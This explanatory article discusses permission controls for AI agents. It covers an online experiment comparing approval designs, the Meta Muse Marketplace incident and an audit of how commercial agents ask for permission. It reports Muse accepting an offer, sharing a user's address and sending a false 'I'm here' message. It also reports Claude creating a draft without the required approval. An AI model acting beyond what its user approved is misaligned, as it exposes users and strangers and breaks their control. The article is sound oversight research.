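Yan ran an online experiment in August 2026 to see how people answer such questions. It had 113 participants in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry. Yan preregistered the study, recording the planned outcomes and analyses before collecting data.

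Each participant supervised an assistant through the same scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and travel planning. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them, such as booking a ride for 35 dollars. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond the goals and included buying a lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

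One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. For a second group of 44, a language model let eight actions run and passed ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. The remaining 35 people first set their own standing rules, one for each of Yan's four categories: spending, sending, deleting and private information.

| | Approve everything | Model review | Own standing rules |
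|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |

After statistical adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), so about 1.4 more unwanted actions per person got through. The group that approved each action still allowed 94% of the required actions, so it wasn't simply refusing more of everything. Standing rules didn't reliably save time either, though Yan expects the saving to grow over time because people set the rules only once.

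### The rule reached the action

The 35 people with standing rules set 140 of them, and 114 were "ask". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories. The 35 participants faced seven overreach actions each, 245 in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these actions, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules turned 199 into prompts. The participants approved 133 of those prompts.

The rule did apply to these actions, so this failure differs from a coverage gap. Yan had checked in advance which rule governed each scripted action, so a wrong label couldn't let one through, and the task required all five actions that fell outside the categories. Every overreach action that ran therefore had either a person's approval or an "allow" rule behind it. Better labels or another enforcement point wouldn't have helped. In the equivalent case at the invented company, the client would correctly stop an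 unplanned invitation to Dana and show the manager her address, and the manager would click "allow".

Nearly all of the difference between the two groups came from how people answered the prompts. If people with standing rules had approved 40% of their 199 overreach prompts, as the first group did, about 80 of those actions would have run. Adding the 15 that ran under "allow" rules gives 95 of 245, or 39%, almost the same as in the first group.

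Why they approved more is unclear. Stricter people may have chosen "never", leaving more lenient ones to answer the prompts. That can't fully explain it, because 60% of all overreach in this group ran, even counting the actions that "never" rules blocked. Fatigue isn't an obvious explanation either, since these people saw fewer prompts than the first group. They may have assumed that an action their own rule sent them for approval was probably acceptable, but the study can't test that.

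Before the simulated day, people answered questions about what an assistant should do by itself. Minutes later, some also approved overreach actions that they had said the assistant should never take. "Ask" rules produced 56 prompts for such actions, and people approved 24 of them.

"Never" would have been the better choice for private information, because neither of the two actions in that category was part of the task. Only 10 people chose it. But the 35 people couldn't know which actions were coming, and "never" rules blocked 11 required actions across the four categories.

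Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, so a company can't conclude that its staff's settings work just because the staff feel confident in them.

Nobody's real money or messages were at risk in the study, and most people finished in about 11 minutes, so they may have been less careful than with their own accounts. The study had no formal ethics review because Yan, the only author, had no access to an ethics board, but the participants gave informed consent. Yan also extended recruitment and assigned all the later recruits to the standing-rules group, so the comparison isn't fully random. This probably didn't produce the result, because the difference was larger, at 25.0 points, among the 94 people from the original random assignment, though only 16 of them had standing rules.

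Standing rules blocked 14.5 points less overreach than model review, but the difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The four categories were also very broad. People might choose "allow" or "never" more often if they could write a rule about one recipient or one amount, so the study is stronger evidence against these four rules than against standing rules in general.

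### What "Always" covered in the Muse case

An "allow" setting caused trouble outside the laboratory in September 2026. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) describes how Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse, Meta's new personal agent, handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace as an experiment. Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup that evening.

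NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* describes the screenshots that Robb published. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 p.m. and waited. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb wasn't available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

Robb wrote on 27 September that Muse had given out his address and agreed to a low price, and hadn't told him until late that night. He said he hadn't approved the arrangement. According to Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, it was still unclear the next day whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted within them.

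SMARTmania's Czech report *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* says that Robb went through the records with Meta's team and then corrected his account of what had happened. During set-up, Muse had asked for permission to send automatic messages to Marketplace buyers, either once or permanently, and Robb had chosen "Allow Always". The messages followed a template containing the pickup address, which he had entered himself. He had still expected Muse to ask him before it accepted an offer.

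| What Muse did | Did "Allow Always" cover it? |
|---|---|
| answered buyers in Robb's name | yes, this was the permission's stated purpose |
| gave the buyer the address | yes, because the template contained it |
| told the buyer that Robb was there | yes, as an automatic message, though nothing checked whether it was true |
| accepted the offer and agreed to the pickup | apparently not by name, but Muse did both through messages that it could already send |

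Meta said its review had found no breach of its privacy controls. It also said it would make the permission prompt clearer, Mint reports. Both statements can be right, because the control worked as set but Robb hadn't understood how much the setting allowed.

The last row of the table shows where Robb's expectation differed from the permission he gave. An agent that deals with a buyer through messages does everything by sending them, including agreeing to a price and inviting a stranger to the door. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* says that Muse is supposed to request permission for sensitive actions such as sending messages. Once Robb had given permanent permission to send messages, however, Muse didn't need separate permission for what they would commit him to.

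The office assistant's `reply_to_ticket` has the same problem. If the manager always allows it, she also allows the assistant to promise Dana a refund. A "send" label doesn't distinguish a promise from a greeting. An effect contract would at least list the data and the recipient, but it would need another entry for commitments.

According to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, Robb later told Muse, "Don't agree for pickup unless you check with me," and Muse accepted this. Unless Meta's software also enforces the rule, it is only an instruction to the model, like the one that failed to protect Summer Yue's inbox. Withdrawing "Allow Always" would be a firmer limit, but Robb would then have to approve messages he is happy for Muse to send.

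### When "ask" doesn't ask

The wording of a setting can also mislead in the other direction. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents between late May and early June 2026. They linked them to a test Gmail account and asked them to draft and send email under each permission setting. They then withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent had really lost it.

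Claude's chatbot let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Michael and Roesner selected "Needs approval" for drafts, but Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that Claude had marked the call as needing no approval. When they asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times and told Anthropic on 2 July. They conclude that a model sometimes decides whether to ask, and that the user can prevent this only by cutting off the tool. This case involved only a draft, so it doesn't show that Claude would send an email without asking.

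The other products had different surprises:

- ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked before every action that needed permission, and users couldn't approve anything in advance.
- ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser. It opened Gmail there without the approval that the chat would have required, which is a coverage gap within one product.
- Claude Cowork kept its access to a folder in old sessions. Its prompt suggested that starting a new task would end the permission, but the old task still had it when someone reopened it.
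- Codex had a clearly marked setting for review by a model, off by default. Once on, it applied to every tool in the session.

These products change often, and researchers outside the companies can't inspect how they make decisions, so the details may already be out of date.

Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 research proposals for letting users set permissions. They looked for three qualities: little work for the user, rules in a precise formal language, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. None of the 21 fully had all three. Sharma and Grossman's AC4A and Prudentia, two of the systems that could serve the invented company, came closest, but AC4A lacks a worked-out formal language and Prudentia still requires a lot of input from its users. Only six proposals clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later. The commercial agents did better at this, with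 exceptions such as Cowork's folder permissions.

### What a permission prompt has to show

Suppose the calendar asks the manager, "Allow the assistant to create events? Once / Always." She could reasonably think that this concerns only her own calendar. A fuller version might read:

> Do you want to always let the assistant create meetings in your work calendar? The calendar will send every guest, including people outside the company, an email in your name with whatever description the assistant writes. This permission applies to all future sessions, and you won't be asked again. It doesn't cover email, shared files or help-desk replies. You can withdraw it in Settings, but you can't recall invitations already sent.

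The prompt names the app and the account, because permission for one calendar doesn't imply permission for another. It also shows what the service does after the call. It is just as important to show which apps a prohibition covers. If the manager sets "never" for messages to outsiders, the screen should list the tools that the rule covers and any that nobody has labelled yet.

The prompt would also have needed to show Robb the stored template with his address filled in and whether Muse could accept an offer by message. For Claude's "Needs approval", the prompt would have to make clear that a model might answer instead of the user.

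Yan also suggests showing people, before they choose a rule, a preview of typical actions and an estimate of how often "ask" would interrupt them. After someone approves several actions for one recipient, the screen could offer "always" for that person and keep asking about new recipients. This would suit the company's rule, since the manager could permit invitations to Dana without permitting them to every supplier. Yan proposes a short countdown for cancelling reversible actions, but it wouldn't cover invitation emails, which can't be reversed.

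Wording permission prompts more clearly may not be enough to stop people from approving overreach. In Yan's experiment, every prompt described the action in plain words with its data, recipient or amount, and people with standing rules still approved two-thirds of the overreach. The prompts didn't say whether the task called for the action. Adding this might help, but people in the model-review group knew that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, and they still approved 46% of the overreach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, finds that earlier work on how developers guide agents reveals little about how they interpret permission requests while an agent is running.

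### Administrators' rules and users' own

An administrator can make the decision that most of Yan's participants postponed. At the invented company, the administrator also has the staff list and knows about the database's automatic emails, while the manager who sees the prompt may know neither. Some rules also protect other people from the user. Michael and Roesner give the example of a customer service agent, which can't let customers set their own permissions. The rule about outsiders partly serves this purpose, since a careless approval can expose a colleague's or customer's data.

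The argument for letting users set their own rules is that the right limit varies from person to person. Michael and Roesner imagine a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. It would be too strict for someone who books through a specialist travel service and too loose for someone who never wants to share passport details. A rule set centrally can also block legitimate work, as Kodathala's list of known payees did.

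Who writes a rule may matter less than whether someone must still approve each action. If the administrator requires approval for every outside message, the manager still has to decide on each one, and may approve them as readily as Yan's participants did. An administrator's "never" or narrow "allow" avoids this problem because it leaves the manager nothing to approve. Yan's experiment covered only personal assistants, with no administrators, so it can't show how well central rules would work in an office.

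At the invented company, the administrator could sensibly forbid the few actions that nobody should take through the assistant, such as running the workflow that mails the price list, and allow internal meetings without a prompt. The administrator could also remove the "always" option from tools that can reach outsiders. Managers could then add stricter rules but not loosen the central ones. "Ask" would remain for cases that depend on circumstances, such as the meeting with Dana. For messages that would do serious harm if they went to the wrong person, the company could require approval from a colleague who didn't give the assistant the task, though these studies didn't test whether a second person would refuse more often.
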